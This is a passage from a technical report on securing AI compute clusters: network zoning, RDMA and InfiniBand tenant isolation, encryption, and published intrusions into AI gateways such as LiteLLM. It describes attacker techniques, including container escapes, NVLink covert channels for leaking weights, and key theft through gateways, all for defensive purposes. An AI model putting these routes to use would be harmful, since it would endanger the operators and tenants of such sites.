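A final rule that blocks all other connections turns the table into an allowlist. The table covers only internal traffic, so connections to and from the internet need separate rules. It also applies only to a model that fits in one inference server. A model spread over several would need another row so that those servers could exchange partial results. A job that lets AI agents run code also needs its own row. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends limiting agents to a strict allowlist where possible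 and routing any network access they need through a monitored gateway.

### Observing before enforcing

Turning on the final rule on the first day would probably stop the site, because people forget some of the connections it needs, often those to background services that every server uses. Guo and colleagues list several of these services for supercomputers, including the name service, the time service, user accounts and log collection.

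The firewall should therefore run at first in observe-only mode, allowing every connection but logging those the rules would have refused. Someone then has to explain each log entry, adding legitimate connections to the table and leaving out old ones that nobody needs. A connection that nobody can explain may come from an intruder.

*Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (Basta, Ikram and colleagues, 2021) describes how microsegmentation tools can use machine learning to generate firewall rules from traffic data. This saves work, but if an intruder is already inside the network when the traffic is recorded, the rules may allow the intruder's connections. The first ShadowRay campaign ran for about six months before Oligo reported it, so a few weeks of recorded traffic can't show that a network was free of intruders.

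A short recording also misses legitimate connections. Dube (2026) points out in *How segmented is my network?* that disaster recovery routes and rarely used management ports may stay idle for days. At the invented site, a week of recording would cover many checkpoints but perhaps no restore from backup or replacement of a failed server. Staff can carry out both on purpose during the observation period.

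In the same paper, Dube examined a public Cisco dataset of traffic that sensors in real company networks had recorded over several days. In the five densest networks, only 1.7% to 10.2% of all possible pairs of hosts had communicated. Most of the connections that a flat network allows are probably useful only to an intruder, so an allowlist may block less legitimate traffic than some people fear.

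Staff can then enforce the rules one zone at a time. The storage servers are a good place to start because they never open a connection in this table, so refusing their attempts should break little. Staff should wait until a job has finished before enforcing the rules on the training servers, since a single wrongly refused connection could stall all 24. A mistake in the management row could lock the administrators out, so they also need a way to undo the rules that doesn't depend on the network they are changing, such as the out-of-band network.

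### What the rules change at the invented site

On a flat network, each of the 60 hosts can open a connection to the 59 others, which makes 60 × 59 = 3,540 pairs. Under the rules in the table, 1,076 of these pairs remain, or 30%.

The number of pairs depends heavily on how finely the operator divides the computing zone. If the site followed NIST's four zones literally, with free traffic inside the computing zone and access from every gateway to all of it, there would be 1,612 pairs. Treating inference and training as separate zones removes 536 of them, leaving the 1,076 in the table. Microsegmentation between two training jobs of 12 servers each would reduce the training row from 552 pairs to 2 × 12 × 11 = 264, and the total to 788.

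Totals are of little use for judging a particular break-in, so the table below gives counts by the intruder's starting point. The last column is a worst case, in which the intruder takes over every host they can connect to and continues from there.

| First host taken over | Direct reach on a flat network | Direct reach with the rules | Reach in any number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway server | 59 | 8 | 16 |
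| Inference server | 59 | 8 | 8 |
| Training server | 59 | 31 | 31 |
| Storage server | 59 | 0 | 0 |
| Management server | 59 | 44 | 44 |
| Workstation | 59 | 5 | 45 |

The gateway servers, which face the internet, benefit most. An intruder on one can reach 8 hosts directly instead of 59, and has to take over an inference server before trying the storage servers. This delays theft of training data and checkpoints more than theft of the finished model, which the inference servers already hold.

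The workstations can connect to only 5 hosts, but one of those is a management server, and from there an intruder can reach all 44 other servers. The 12 pairs of hosts that make this possible are about 1% of the total. In the supercomputers that Guo and colleagues describe, administrators reach the management zone through extra controls, such as a bastion host (a guarded server that acts as the entrance) or a virtual private network with a separate login. NSA and partner agencies call for multi-factor authentication and dedicated workstations for administrative access. Employees who only use the models don't need the connection to the management server. Without it, an intruder on one of their workstations could eventually reach 20 hosts instead of 45.

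The zero for storage servers understates the risk they pose. A rule controls which machine opens a connection, but data flows both ways once it is open. An intruder on a storage server could put harmful code into a file and wait for a training server to load it. A rule based on ports also can't distinguish reading from writing. Guo and Tomlinson describe object storage as having two basic operations, PUT to write and GET to read. An inference server needs only GET for the weights, so the storage system's own permissions should deny it PUT. Otherwise an intruder on that server could replace the model over a connection that the firewall allows.

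### Ways to enforce the division

Operators can enforce the same table of connections with separate cables, settings on shared switches, or software on each server. An air gap goes further and leaves no network connection to the outside.

| Method | Protection | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical separation | A wrong setting on one network can't open another | Extra switches, cables and network cards | A machine with ports on two networks joins them |
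| Virtual networks | Keeps groups of machines apart on shared switches | Little hardware, careful configuration | One wrong setting joins two networks |
| Microsegmentation | Keeps single servers, containers or jobs apart | Software to run and many rules to maintain | Rules go out of date, or an intruder takes over the system that distributes them |
| Air gap | Removes every network route to the outside | No online service, and people carry in each update | Infected drives, insiders, a forgotten cable |

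Guo and colleagues highly recommend several physical networks for supercomputers. Each network has its own range of private addresses, and traffic does not cross between networks, which makes monitoring easier. When one network fails, administrators can use another to find the fault. But physical separation does little against an intruder on a training server, because the server has a port on nearly every network.

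Controls between zones can slow traffic. According to Guo and colleagues, supercomputer sites often avoid placing a firewall in front of their data transfer nodes because it would slow transfers. Dube cites a 2020 test of microsegmentation by Mujib and Sari that found minimal delay and no lost packets. That result may not apply to accelerator networks, where RDMA traffic needs its own controls.

A site that answers customers over the internet cannot be completely air-gapped. The invented site could still air-gap its training servers and some of its storage, and carry each finished 400 GB model across by hand on one portable drive. Guo and Tomlinson mention that air gaps are sometimes necessary to keep training data untainted and legally compliant. The gap has to be complete, since an attack can spread to machines that have no internet connection of their own, as the second ShadowRay campaign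 did.

For a site of this size, a mixture is probably the best value. Separate switches for the out-of-band network protect the controllers that can rewrite every server's firmware, and cheap switches are enough because they carry so little traffic. Virtual networks with a firewall between them can divide the zones. Microsegmentation is most useful among the training servers, which account for half of the remaining pairs.

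### Evidence that segmentation slows intruders

No published experiment seems to compare attacks on an AI cluster with and without zones. The evidence comes from models of office networks and from small test networks, and some comes from people who sell or build the products.

Basta and colleagues produced the most detailed model, using the firewall rules of a university and a care organisation. They compared each network's rules with a hypothetical flat version in which every host could connect to every other. One of the four authors works for ditno, which sells microsegmentation.

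| | University | Care organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | 300 | 238 |
| Permitted connections, flat | 90,000 | 56,644 |
| Permitted connections, segmented | 4,045 | 3,007 |
| Fall in direct reach | 95.5% | 94.7% |
| Fall in reach over any number of steps | 5.6% | 27.3% |
| Average steps from one host to another (flat: 1) | 2.14 | 2.17 |

Segmentation removed about 95% of the direct connections, but at the university an intruder with enough patience and skill could still get from almost any host to almost any other. The main effect was to double the number of steps, which helps because each extra step takes work and gives the defenders another chance to notice. If they had a 30% chance of noticing each step, they would catch 51% of two-step intrusions.

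Basta and colleagues also estimated how likely an intruder was to take over each machine at the university, given its known software flaws. Segmentation improved this risk score by only 20% on average, because it left the flaws in place. The paper's headline improvement of 60% to 90% doesn't reflect this figure or the small fall in multi-step reach. The paper also makes segmentation look more effective by comparing it with a completely flat network, which is rare in practice.

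The university's multi-step reach barely fell because shared management services, such as user accounts, backups and the name service, connect to nearly everything. The invented site could easily have the same problem. Its table has no row for servers that need to look up a name or send a log. If the operator let all 44 servers connect to one management server for this, and that server could still log in to all of them, the number of hosts that an intruder on a gateway could eventually reach would rise from 16 to 44. Using a separate machine for names and logs that isn't allowed to open connections to the others would avoid this.

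A single score for the whole network can hide such a problem. Dube proposes "segmentedness", the share of host pairs that may not communicate:

*S* = 1 − *E* / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Here *n* is the number of hosts and *E* is the number of pairs that may communicate, whichever side opens the connection. The invented site has 1,770 pairs of hosts, and the rules allow 800 of them to communicate, so *S* is about 0.55. Letting the servers connect back to the management server wouldn't change *S*, because those pairs already count as connected. Dube acknowledges that the measure ignores direction, ports, multi-step movement and the arrangement of connections. It is better suited to tracking gradual change in a large network, where testing 97 random pairs is enough to estimate *S* to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

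If a few well-connected machines create most of the danger, it makes sense to restrict them first. *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019) supports this with a model of which users can log in to which hosts. In the model, removing 15% of these permissions, beginning with the best-connected hosts, cut an intruder's reach to nearly a third. This required more accounts per user, which people may be reluctant to accept.

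Tests with real traffic are much smaller. *Breaking Ambient Trust* (2026) used three virtual machines, with two user machines in one part of the network and a server in another. The firewall allowed one user machine to reach the server and blocked the other, but it didn't restrict traffic between the two user machines. An attacker still reached the server in all seven variants of the attack. The researchers then added NetZone, which attaches each user's permissions to the traffic in the network. It stopped all seven variants and kept legitimate traffic at 99.9% of its speed. The test is tiny and the researchers built NetZone themselves, but it exposes a general weakness of firewalls between zones, which can't protect a server from a machine that has permission to reach it.

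*Implementation of Dynamic Microsegmentation for a Multi-Robot Network* (2026) tested a quarantine. The researchers marked three robots as infected, and a commercial tool, Xshield, moved them to a separate segment. The controller's attempts to contact an infected robot then failed. This confirms that the tool can cut off a machine once someone has flagged it, but the test did not measure how far an intruder would get before that.

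Dube's review mentions another direct comparison, in which Bredesen and Mujeye (2025) simulated an attack on a flat network and on a segmented one. Firewalls between the zones reduced successful lateral movement. Together, these studies make it likely that zones slow an intruder down, but none gives a percentage that an AI site could use in planning.

### Whether zero trust makes zones obsolete

Dividing the network may seem redundant if the system checks identity and permission for every request. Guo and Tomlinson write that traditional measures such as firewalls are often inadequate against internal threats, stolen credentials and supply chain attacks. In the test with three virtual machines, too, a check on each user succeeded where a firewall had failed.

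But much AI infrastructure can't make such checks. For Ollama, Ray's dashboard and many shared file systems, a rule about who may connect is often the only barrier, so removing it to adopt zero trust would leave them unprotected.

Even software that checks every request has to receive it first, and a flaw may let an attacker take over before the check happens. Basta and colleagues cite SMBGhost, a flaw in Windows file sharing that let attackers run their own code. If the rules allow only database queries to reach a database server, nobody can exploit the flaw there, even before a fix exists.

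Zero trust programmes rely on segmentation. CISA (2025) called microsegmentation a "critical component" of zero trust when it announced its guidance. It describes traditional microsegments as smaller zones with finer, manually written rules. Guo and Tomlinson recommend zero trust for a data centre they have already divided into four zones.

Another reason to keep zones is that they can be set up sooner than a full zero trust programme. NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) lists 42 capabilities and 91 activities for reaching the US defence department's target level. A site with 60 hosts could write and enforce a seven-row zone table long before it finished such a programme.

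Zero trust is most useful on the connections that the zones have to leave open. At the invented site, all 12 workstations may connect to the management server, and the firewall allows the connection whether the user is an administrator, a researcher submitting a job or a thief with a stolen laptop. Checking each request could let the researcher start a job but not log in to a storage server, and could block the thief entirely.

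## Keeping tenants and jobs apart on the accelerator network

Most of a cluster's traffic stays within one zone, where training servers exchange it over the accelerator network. In many clusters, several tenants (customers or teams) share the hardware, and none should be able to read, change or slow down another's work. In the examples below, two tenants at the invented site each run a training job on 12 of the 24 training servers.

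### Why ordinary firewalls do not fit

An RDMA transfer takes three steps:

1. A program asks the operating system to open a connection endpoint, or queue pair, on the network card and to register a region of memory. The card issues a key for that region.
2. The program sends the region's address and key to its partner on another server.
3. The partner's card includes both in its requests. The receiving card checks the key, then reads or writes the memory.

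The operating system takes part only in the set-up. Even there, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MTRDMA*, explain, it passes the commands to the card without interpreting them. It never handles the data that follows, so firewall rules and monitoring programs on the server can neither stop that data nor record it. (Flow records from the network cards can fill part of the gap.)

Going back to sending the data through the operating system would make transfers much slower. In *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*, Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes on 40 Gbit/s cards. RDMA, which bypasses the operating system, carried 37.2 Gbit/s with a delay of 0.74 microseconds, while ordinary TCP connections carried 21.6 Gbit/s with a delay of 8.95.

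A separate firewall between the servers would need enormous capacity. If each training server at the invented site had eight GPUs with 400 Gbit/s each, the 24 servers could together send 76.8 Tbit/s, or 7,680 times what the internet link carries. Any delay the firewall added would recur at every training step, because all the servers wait for the slowest one. The Foundation for American Innovation concludes that accelerator networks lack points where traffic can be inspected and rules enforced. Its analysis covers data centres with a single owner and tenant, so the problem isn't limited to clouds.

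The memory keys are a weak substitute for a firewall. *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) showed that an attacker who guessed a region's key and address could read or overwrite the memory, but it left real attacks to later work. *NeVerMore* (2022) showed that a user without administrator rights could insert packets into the RDMA connections of other users on the same machine, partly because a packet identifies the receiving connection but not the sending one. Separation therefore has to stop one tenant's packets before they reach another tenant's memory.

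### InfiniBand partition keys

An InfiniBand network has a central program, the subnet manager, that configures every card and switch. It can divide the network into partitions, which work in four steps according to NVIDIA's security guide:

1. An administrator assigns each network card to a partition by its GUID, a 64-bit hardware identifier.
2. The subnet manager writes the partition's key into a table on the card and, if the administrator has turned on enforcement there, on the neighbouring switch port.
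3. The sending card puts a key in every packet. A program can choose only among the keys in its card's table.
4. The switch and the receiving card look for the key in their own tables and discard the packet if it isn't there.

The key has 16 bits, of which 15 identify the partition and one marks the member as full or limited. Full members can communicate with everyone in the partition, but limited members can't communicate with each other. For example, if a shared storage server is a full member and the servers of two tenants are limited members, both tenants can reach the storage but not each other.

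Partitions stop ordinary traffic between tenants, even if a tenant controls the operating system. But they depend on the subnet manager and the identity of each card. Oracle had to protect both when it began renting out whole InfiniBand servers, because its tenants have full administrator rights on those servers.

| What a tenant might try | Oracle's remedy |
|---|---|
| Give a card the GUID of another tenant's card | A file lists which card belongs at each switch port, and the subnet manager disables a port with the wrong one |
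| Send false configuration commands | Every device has its own management key, which changes daily, and the card's firmware blocks such commands from the tenant's server |
| Take over as subnet manager | The real one has the highest priority and hands over only to a program with a secret key |
| Install card firmware that ignores partitions | The card accepts only signed firmware, and the switch checks the partition key again |
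| Flood the subnet manager with requests | The manager's network card limits the rate, both overall and per server |

The first of these attacks could do damage even if it didn't give the attacker access. A subnet manager that finds two cards with the same GUID normally disables both, so a tenant could disconnect another tenant's card by copying its GUID. Oracle records the GUIDs in the factory, before any tenant can change them.

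The management key can also expire. NVIDIA's guide says that a device that receives a wrong key reports it to the subnet manager, and that the key stops protecting the device if the manager doesn't respond within a set period. This allows recovery after a failure, but it gives an attacker a reason to disable the manager. An operator can make the protection permanent by setting the period to zero.

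Many operators probably use few of these defences. NVIDIA admits that InfiniBand's isolation features are underused because fewer people understand InfiniBand than Ethernet. NVIDIA's management software now offers three ready-made security profiles, and only the strictest turns on the full set of management keys and rate limits. The software can also check the settings and score the network's security.

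NVIDIA's announcement of these profiles describes tenants as "cryptographically and logically separated", which is misleading. According to NVIDIA's security guide, InfiniBand keys are access tokens and are not used for encryption. Someone who taps a cable or controls a switch could still read the traffic.

### Virtual networks on Ethernet

On Ethernet, virtual networks can separate tenants as well as kinds of traffic. Each virtual local area network (VLAN) is identified by a 12-bit number, which allows about 4,000 networks. A newer method, VXLAN, wraps the whole packet in another that carries a 24-bit network number. This allows about 16 million networks, and the wrapped packets can cross ordinary routers.

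The invented site uses RoCE, so it could put each job's 12 servers in their own virtual network. The switches would block traffic between jobs. When a job ends, the scheduler has to move the job's ports to the next tenant's network. If it misses one, the next tenant may have another tenant's server in its network.

On Oracle's RoCE clusters, a server can't access the accelerator network until it has proved its identity through 802.1X, a standard for admitting machines to a switch port. Oracle's control system then configures the port for the right cluster. The admission system is on a separate network and the switches enforce the division, so even a tenant with full control of a server can't change which network it joins.

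Juniper's *EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Fabric* describes a finer division, in which a tenant may rent one GPU or several GPUs in different servers. This makes better use of the hardware, but two tenants may share a server. The switches can't prevent an attack inside a shared server, so the separation also depends on that server's software.

### NVLink partitions

NVLink needs its own partitions because its traffic doesn't pass through the InfiniBand or Ethernet switches. In a rack where NVLink joins 72 GPUs, two tenants could be in separate virtual networks and still share the faster NVLink connection. An NVLink partition limits which GPUs can reach each other's memory.

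A tenant's boundary therefore consists of several settings that must be consistent. Netris (2026) sells software that translates one definition of a tenant into Ethernet networks, InfiniBand partitions and NVLink partitions. Without such a tool, an operator has to remember to update each setting whenever a server is reassigned to another tenant.

Blocking direct access doesn't necessarily stop information from leaking through shared hardware. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Nazaraliyev and colleagues (2025) used the timing of NVLink traffic and its activity counters to infer what other programs were doing. They could recognise which of 18 applications was running, and the leak also crossed between virtual machines on Google's cloud. Two cooperating programs could also send each other hidden messages at just over 70 kbit/s. At that rate, sending out the invented site's 400 GB of weights would take nearly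 a year and a half, but a 256-bit encryption key would take about four milliseconds. The paper suggests restricting access to the counters and making the clock less precise.

### Rules on the network card

The network card handles every RDMA packet, so it is a natural place to enforce rules. A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors, memory and operating system. *SkimROOT* (2025) uses NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a DPU with 16 processor cores and a 400 Gbit/s connection. An operator can keep firewall rules on the DPU, where an intruder who has taken over the server cannot reach them.

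A DPU can enforce separation only if the traffic passes through its controls. BlueField-3 has one mode in which it handles all of the server's traffic and another in which traffic can bypass it, so the card's presence doesn't prove that it enforces anything. An auditor should check which mode the card is in and whether an administrator on the server could change it.

Speed is another limit. *TurboRetry* (2026) notes that using the DPU's processors adds delay because traffic has to detour inside the card. Simple rules that the card's fixed hardware can apply suit training traffic better than programs that examine each packet.

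An experimental card shows that closer inspection is possible. *RoCE BALBOA* (Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025) describes a 100 Gbit/s RDMA card built from programmable chips, with a small neural network that looks for executable programs hidden in the data. It detected 97.8% of packets that contained only such a program and 89.4% of programs embedded in larger messages, without slowing the traffic. The paper reports no false-alarm rate, which could determine whether the method is usable. At full speed, the card handles about 3 million 4 kB packets a second, so one false alarm per million packets would mean about three a second. The researchers also trained the detector on files such as tables and images, which look quite different from the gradients of a training job.

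### Tenants that share a network card

Even when a network card keeps two tenants' data apart, one tenant can severely slow the other. The card holds the details of active connections in a small, fast memory, about 2 MB on the common card that Wang and colleagues tested. If one tenant fills that memory, the card has to fetch the other's connection details from the server repeatedly.

In their test, a tenant was sending data at 91.5 Gbit/s when a neighbour opened 100 connections and sent tiny messages over them. The first tenant's speed fell to 3.3 Gbit/s, although the link was less than half full. Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Noisy Neighbor*, found a similar drop on BlueField-3, from 26.6 to 1.6 Gbit/s. Each container had its own virtual network card, a common way of dividing a physical one, but the virtual cards shared internal memory.

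Sharing the bandwidth fairly doesn't solve this. Wang and colleagues tried two systems designed for that purpose, and the victim still lost 87% to 88% of its speed. Their own system, MTRDMA, limits how many connections each tenant can open, which reduced the loss to 0.08%. Part of it runs inside the tenant's own program, where a determined tenant can bypass it, so they also set a coarser limit in the operating system. They describe the result as a way to contain resource use, not as a security boundary. Kim and colleagues propose slowing down abusive tenants from within the card but haven't built the system.

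Large jobs can come close to these limits. On the card that Wang and colleagues used, problems begin somewhere between 50 and 100 connections per port. If two jobs each ran on all 24 training servers and shared their cards, each card would need at least 2 × 23 = 46 connections to reach the other servers directly. Giving each job its own 12 servers would reduce this minimum to 11.

### Encryption between servers

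Partitions and virtual networks control where packets go, but anyone who gets hold of a packet can read it because RDMA has no built-in encryption. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) explains that TLS, the usual web encryption, doesn't suit RDMA because RDMA bypasses the software that would apply it. Many RDMA cards therefore encrypt packets in hardware, for example with Google's PSP protocol.

The performance overhead of encryption depends on where it takes place. Heer and colleagues compared encryption on a server's processor with encryption on their experimental card, and Bångsbo and colleagues used a programmable switch. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a server with eight GPUs in confidential mode, which encrypts data moving between the processor and the GPUs and over NVLink.

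| Where encryption takes place | Measured result | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Server processor with 16 cores | About 29 Gbit/s on a 100 Gbit/s link | Heer and colleagues |
| Experimental network card | Full 100 Gbit/s, with 25 nanoseconds of extra delay | Heer and colleagues |
| Programmable switch | 1.9 Gbit/s at most | Bångsbo and colleagues |
| NVLink between GPUs | 11% to 18% less bandwidth | Asad and Grunseid |
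| Confidential mode, training | Usually 10% to 13% slower, 24% with 8-bit numbers | Asad and Grunseid |
| Confidential mode, answering requests | 1% to 3% slower if well configured | Asad and Grunseid |

Encryption on the card looks by far the best option for traffic between servers, but the 25-nanosecond figure may be optimistic. Heer and colleagues used a simple method that turns identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks, so patterns remain visible. Bångsbo and colleagues used the same method and note that experts generally advise against it. Commercial cards may also be slower, since Heer and colleagues cite evidence that BlueField's encryption hardware can't keep up with the card's full speed.

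Encryption alone doesn't stop an attacker from recording a valid packet and sending it again. Ultra Ethernet, a new standard for AI networks, numbers packets to prevent this. According to *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025), the receiver saves the last number when a connection closes and later rejects packets with lower numbers. This usually doesn't delay the start of a new connection.

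Confidential mode protects data even from the server's operator, which partitions can't do. It slows responses to requests only modestly, although Asad and Grunseid found performance losses of 30% to 40% with unsuitable software settings and about 14% when the answers were short. It slows training more because the GPUs exchange so much data. A slowdown of 10% to 13% would have added about a week to Lablup's 55-day training run.

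Even that estimate leaves out traffic between servers, which Asad and Grunseid didn't measure. In confidential mode, the network card can't write directly to a GPU's memory. Data has to go through the server's main memory and then over an encrypted path of about 10 GB/s (80 Gbit/s), a fifth of the 400 Gbit/s each GPU has in the fastest clusters described earlier. An emerging standard called TDISP could remove the detour, but Asad and Grunseid's hardware didn't yet support it. For now, confidential mode is much easier to justify for a model that fits in one server than for a large training job.

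### One tenant per machine

Giving each tenant whole servers avoids many of these problems. Tenants then don't share network cards or GPUs, and a flaw in the container software doesn't directly expose another tenant's data. The switches still have to keep the servers apart, and the operator has to clean each server before the next tenant gets it.

Giving each tenant a whole server can leave hardware idle. A tenant who needs three of a server's eight GPUs leaves five unused. Large training jobs fill whole servers anyway, so there is seldom a good reason to mix tenants on a training server. Small inference jobs are harder to place. Virtual machines are a reasonable compromise for them because they isolate tenants better than containers do, although *NVBleed* shows that some information may still leak.

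### Escaping from a container

An intruder can bypass well-designed network divisions by breaking out of a container and taking over the server. In July 2025 Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* described such a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to GPUs. A helper program ran with full rights on the server but accepted settings from the container. A malicious container could use those settings to make the helper run the attacker's code, giving the attacker complete control of the server and every other tenant's data on it.

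Wiz, a cloud security company, estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments. The attack arrived inside the container, so the server didn't have to be open to the internet. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes the flaw, and administrators who can't update yet can turn off the faulty helper. Sources disagree about which version of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on clusters, is repaired. The Hacker News (2025) gives 25.3.1, but Wiz lists that version as affected, so it is safer for administrators to check the version of the toolkit itself.

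Wiz had found a similar flaw in the same toolkit in 2024. Wiz advises operators never to rely on containers alone and to add at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine.

The network can still limit the damage, because an intruder who controls the server controls any rules in its operating system but not those on the switches. At the invented site, an intruder who escaped on one of the first tenant's 12 servers could not reach the second tenant's servers. But if the two tenants shared that server, it would belong to both virtual networks, and the intruder could reach all 24 servers.

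### Shared services behind the jobs

Tenants with separate servers may still depend on the same scheduler, message queue or container registry. Jobs have to contact some of these services to run, so the network rules allow those connections. Many operators use Kubernetes for scheduling, and Juniper describes how Kubernetes namespaces and access roles separate tenants within a shared cluster.

In 2024, Wiz showed the consequences of poor separation between tenants at several AI hosting services. At Replicate, its researchers uploaded a model that ran their code and used it to reach a queue that handled many customers' requests. An attacker with that access could have read or changed the requests and answers. Replicate fixed the flaw and added encryption to its internal traffic.

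At Hugging Face, a malicious model could obtain the credentials of the machine it was running on and use them to get further into the shared cluster. Hugging Face fixed the problems it learned of. The general remedy is to block containers from reaching the internal address that gives out such credentials.

At SAP AI Core, a training job could get past the internal traffic rules and reach services that required no login, including one with administrator rights over the whole cluster. SAP fixed these flaws as well. In all three cases, the attacker began as an ordinary customer, so requiring customers to log in to the platform would not have stopped the attack. Internal services need their own logins, and each tenant's credentials should work only for that tenant's data.

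### Data left behind and baseboard controllers

A GPU's memory may still hold one tenant's data when the next tenant's job starts. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the new tenant could read this data if the system doesn't clear the memory properly. Network rules can't prevent this because the data never crosses the network. The operator has to clear or reset the GPU between tenants, and can test the procedure by writing a known pattern in one job and searching for it in the next.

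Firmware can similarly carry an attack from one tenant to another. Guo and Tomlinson point out that malicious firmware survives installing a new operating system and even replacing the disks. They consider attacks on the start-up firmware feasible when a tenant rents a whole server or an intruder takes over the baseboard management controller (BMC). Firmware checks between tenants are therefore more important when each machine has one tenant at a time, because that tenant has full access to the server.

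BMCs also provide a route between servers. Each has a port on the out-of-band network, and if that network is flat, an intruder who compromises one BMC can attack all the others, however carefully the operator has divided the accelerator network. At the invented site, which has 48 servers, the intruder could attack the other 47 BMCs and perhaps take control of every server's power and firmware.

BMCs have little reason to contact one another. The switches can refuse those connections and let only one management server open connections to the BMCs. With 48 BMCs, this reduces the permitted pairs from 48 × 47 = 2,256 to 48. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the whole management network as "Tier-0", the most sensitive level, because a break-in there can spread across the cluster. The management server needs especially strong protection because it can still reach every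 BMC.

### Training one model at several sites

Some developers train a single model in several data centres because one site can't supply enough power or cooling. Microsoft, for example, links its sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could intercept or alter the traffic on such links.

The connection carries gradients, weights or both, so a successful eavesdropper may be able to collect a whole model without breaking into either site. Its routine traffic also makes theft harder to notice. If the invented site sent its 400 GB of weights to a partner site once an hour, each transfer would occupy its 10 Gbit/s link for 320 seconds, and an alarm based on volume alone would go off 24 times a day. The staff would soon have to switch the alarm off or exempt the partner's address.

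Partition keys and virtual networks do not protect data on cables outside the building, so these links need encryption. Encryption is easier to justify there than inside a cluster because there are far fewer links to protect and the delay it adds is small compared with the travel time. Light takes about half a millisecond to travel 100 km through fibre, which is 20,000 times the 25 nanoseconds that encryption added on Heer and colleagues' card.

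The encryption has to detect changes as well as hide the contents. An attacker who can't read the gradients might still damage the model by altering them, and every server that uses the result would apply the corrupted update. Each site should also limit what the other can reach. If the partner's training servers only need to exchange gradients with the local ones, they should have no connection to the local storage or management servers, so that a break-in at one site doesn't spread to the other.

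## Protecting the gateway that receives requests

An operator normally knows who its tenants and partner sites are, but the AI gateway has to accept connections from people the operator knows nothing about. To serve them, the gateway needs keys and passwords that an intruder would want.

### What a gateway does with a request

A gateway manages keys as well as limiting, filtering, routing and logging requests. An application sends it a virtual key issued by the gateway's operator. The gateway looks up the key in its database and checks how much the key's owner may still use or spend. If the request is for an outside provider, the gateway replaces the virtual key with the provider's key, and when the answer comes back, it charges the owner for the tokens. Applications therefore don't need the providers' keys. The gateway stores them for every provider that the organisation uses (Palmer, 2026,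 *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*).

The gateway faces the internet and holds provider keys, a database login and records of conversations. A single stored key can be worth a lot of money. *CVE-2026-42208*, a Sysdig analysis (Clark, 2026), gives the example of an OpenAI key with a five-figure monthly spending cap. Many gateways also connect models to tools such as databases and code repositories through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and an intruder may be able to use those tools too.

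LiteLLM is the gateway in most of the published break-ins. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, reports that about a third of the cloud environments in Wiz's data contain it. Wiz also tested 3,074 LiteLLM servers on the internet and found that 294 of them (9.6%) accepted the default master key or needed no key. The master key gives full control of the gateway, so an outsider could take over any of those 294 servers without using a software flaw. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* dates the test to February 2026.

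### Microsoft's three intrusions

In August, Microsoft (2026) described intrusions into three AI software products: LiteLLM; RAGFlow, which lets models answer from a company's documents; and Kestra, which runs automated workflows. Microsoft has high confidence that all three intrusions began at an interface open to the internet.

The intruders at the LiteLLM gateway went through six stages:

1. They got in, probably by combining two flaws that let them run commands through a function for testing tools. A filter that opened only the ordinary request functions to the internet would probably have stopped them. A firewall rule for the gateway's port would not, because the test function uses the same port.
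2. They read the provider keys, the master key and the database login from the gateway's settings, and sent them out. No network rule can stop a program from reading data on its own machine, but an outbound allowlist would have blocked the transfer. The intruders had three transfer programs to try in turn, which would not have helped them, because an allowlist restricts destinations.
3. They downloaded a program disguised as a normal Linux service from a bare numerical address. An outbound allowlist would have stopped this as well. A list of forbidden domain names would not, because the address had no name.
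4. They removed rival miners and prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency. A miner normally gets its work from a mining pool on the internet, so without outbound access it would have earned them nothing.
5. They used the database login to copy the gateway's model settings and virtual keys, and sent them out in small pieces. Restricting the database to the gateway would not have stopped them, because they were on the gateway. It would have stopped them from using the login from their own machines.
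6. They added a login key of their own so that they could return. A rule against remote logins from the internet would have made that key useless to them. Their program also contacted them regularly, partly through lookups of domain names, so the outbound rules have to cover those lookups too.

The RAGFlow intruders wanted only keys. They first made the server fetch an outside web address, probably as a test, and several days later they were running their own code on the server. An outbound allowlist would have blocked and logged that first request, giving staff several days' warning. An allowlist is harder to maintain for RAGFlow than for a gateway if users want RAGFlow to fetch documents from any website.

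Next, the intruders changed RAGFlow's start-up files so that it loaded their code every time it started. Whenever a user entered a provider key, the code sent the intruders a copy. Network rules could not have prevented the change to the files, but an outbound allowlist would have blocked the copies. If the staff replaced the company's keys before cleaning the server, the code would send the intruders the new keys too.

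In the Kestra case, the intruders probably used a flaw that bypassed the login. They then created a workflow to run their commands, a normal use of the software. Only staff need to reach such a system, so a rule that allowed only traffic from the office network would have stopped the intrusion at the start.

The operator had given Kestra's container access to the Docker socket, a local channel for controlling all the containers on a machine. The intruders used it to read the settings of other containers, which often include passwords and keys. None of this crossed the network, so neither zones nor microsegmentation between servers would have helped. Keeping the socket out of the container removes this route.

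The Kestra intruders also downloaded a miner from a public software site and connected it to a mining pool on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, so a rule based on ports would have let the traffic through. A list of permitted domain names would have blocked the pool, and also the download unless the list included the software site. The intruders later collected more data and saved it in Kestra's own storage. Outbound rules could have missed this theft, because the intruders could presumably fetch the data through the open interface they had used to get in.

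Zones would have had a limited effect on these intrusions, because most of what the intruders took was on the first machine they reached or one permitted connection away from it. Keeping management interfaces off the internet and refusing unlisted outbound connections, both at the edge of the site, would have done more to limit the intrusions.

### The LiteLLM flaws of 2026

One serious flaw in LiteLLM was in how it checked keys. It put whatever a visitor sent as a key straight into a database query, so an attacker could send part of a query instead and read the database. The attacker needed no account because this happened before the login was complete.

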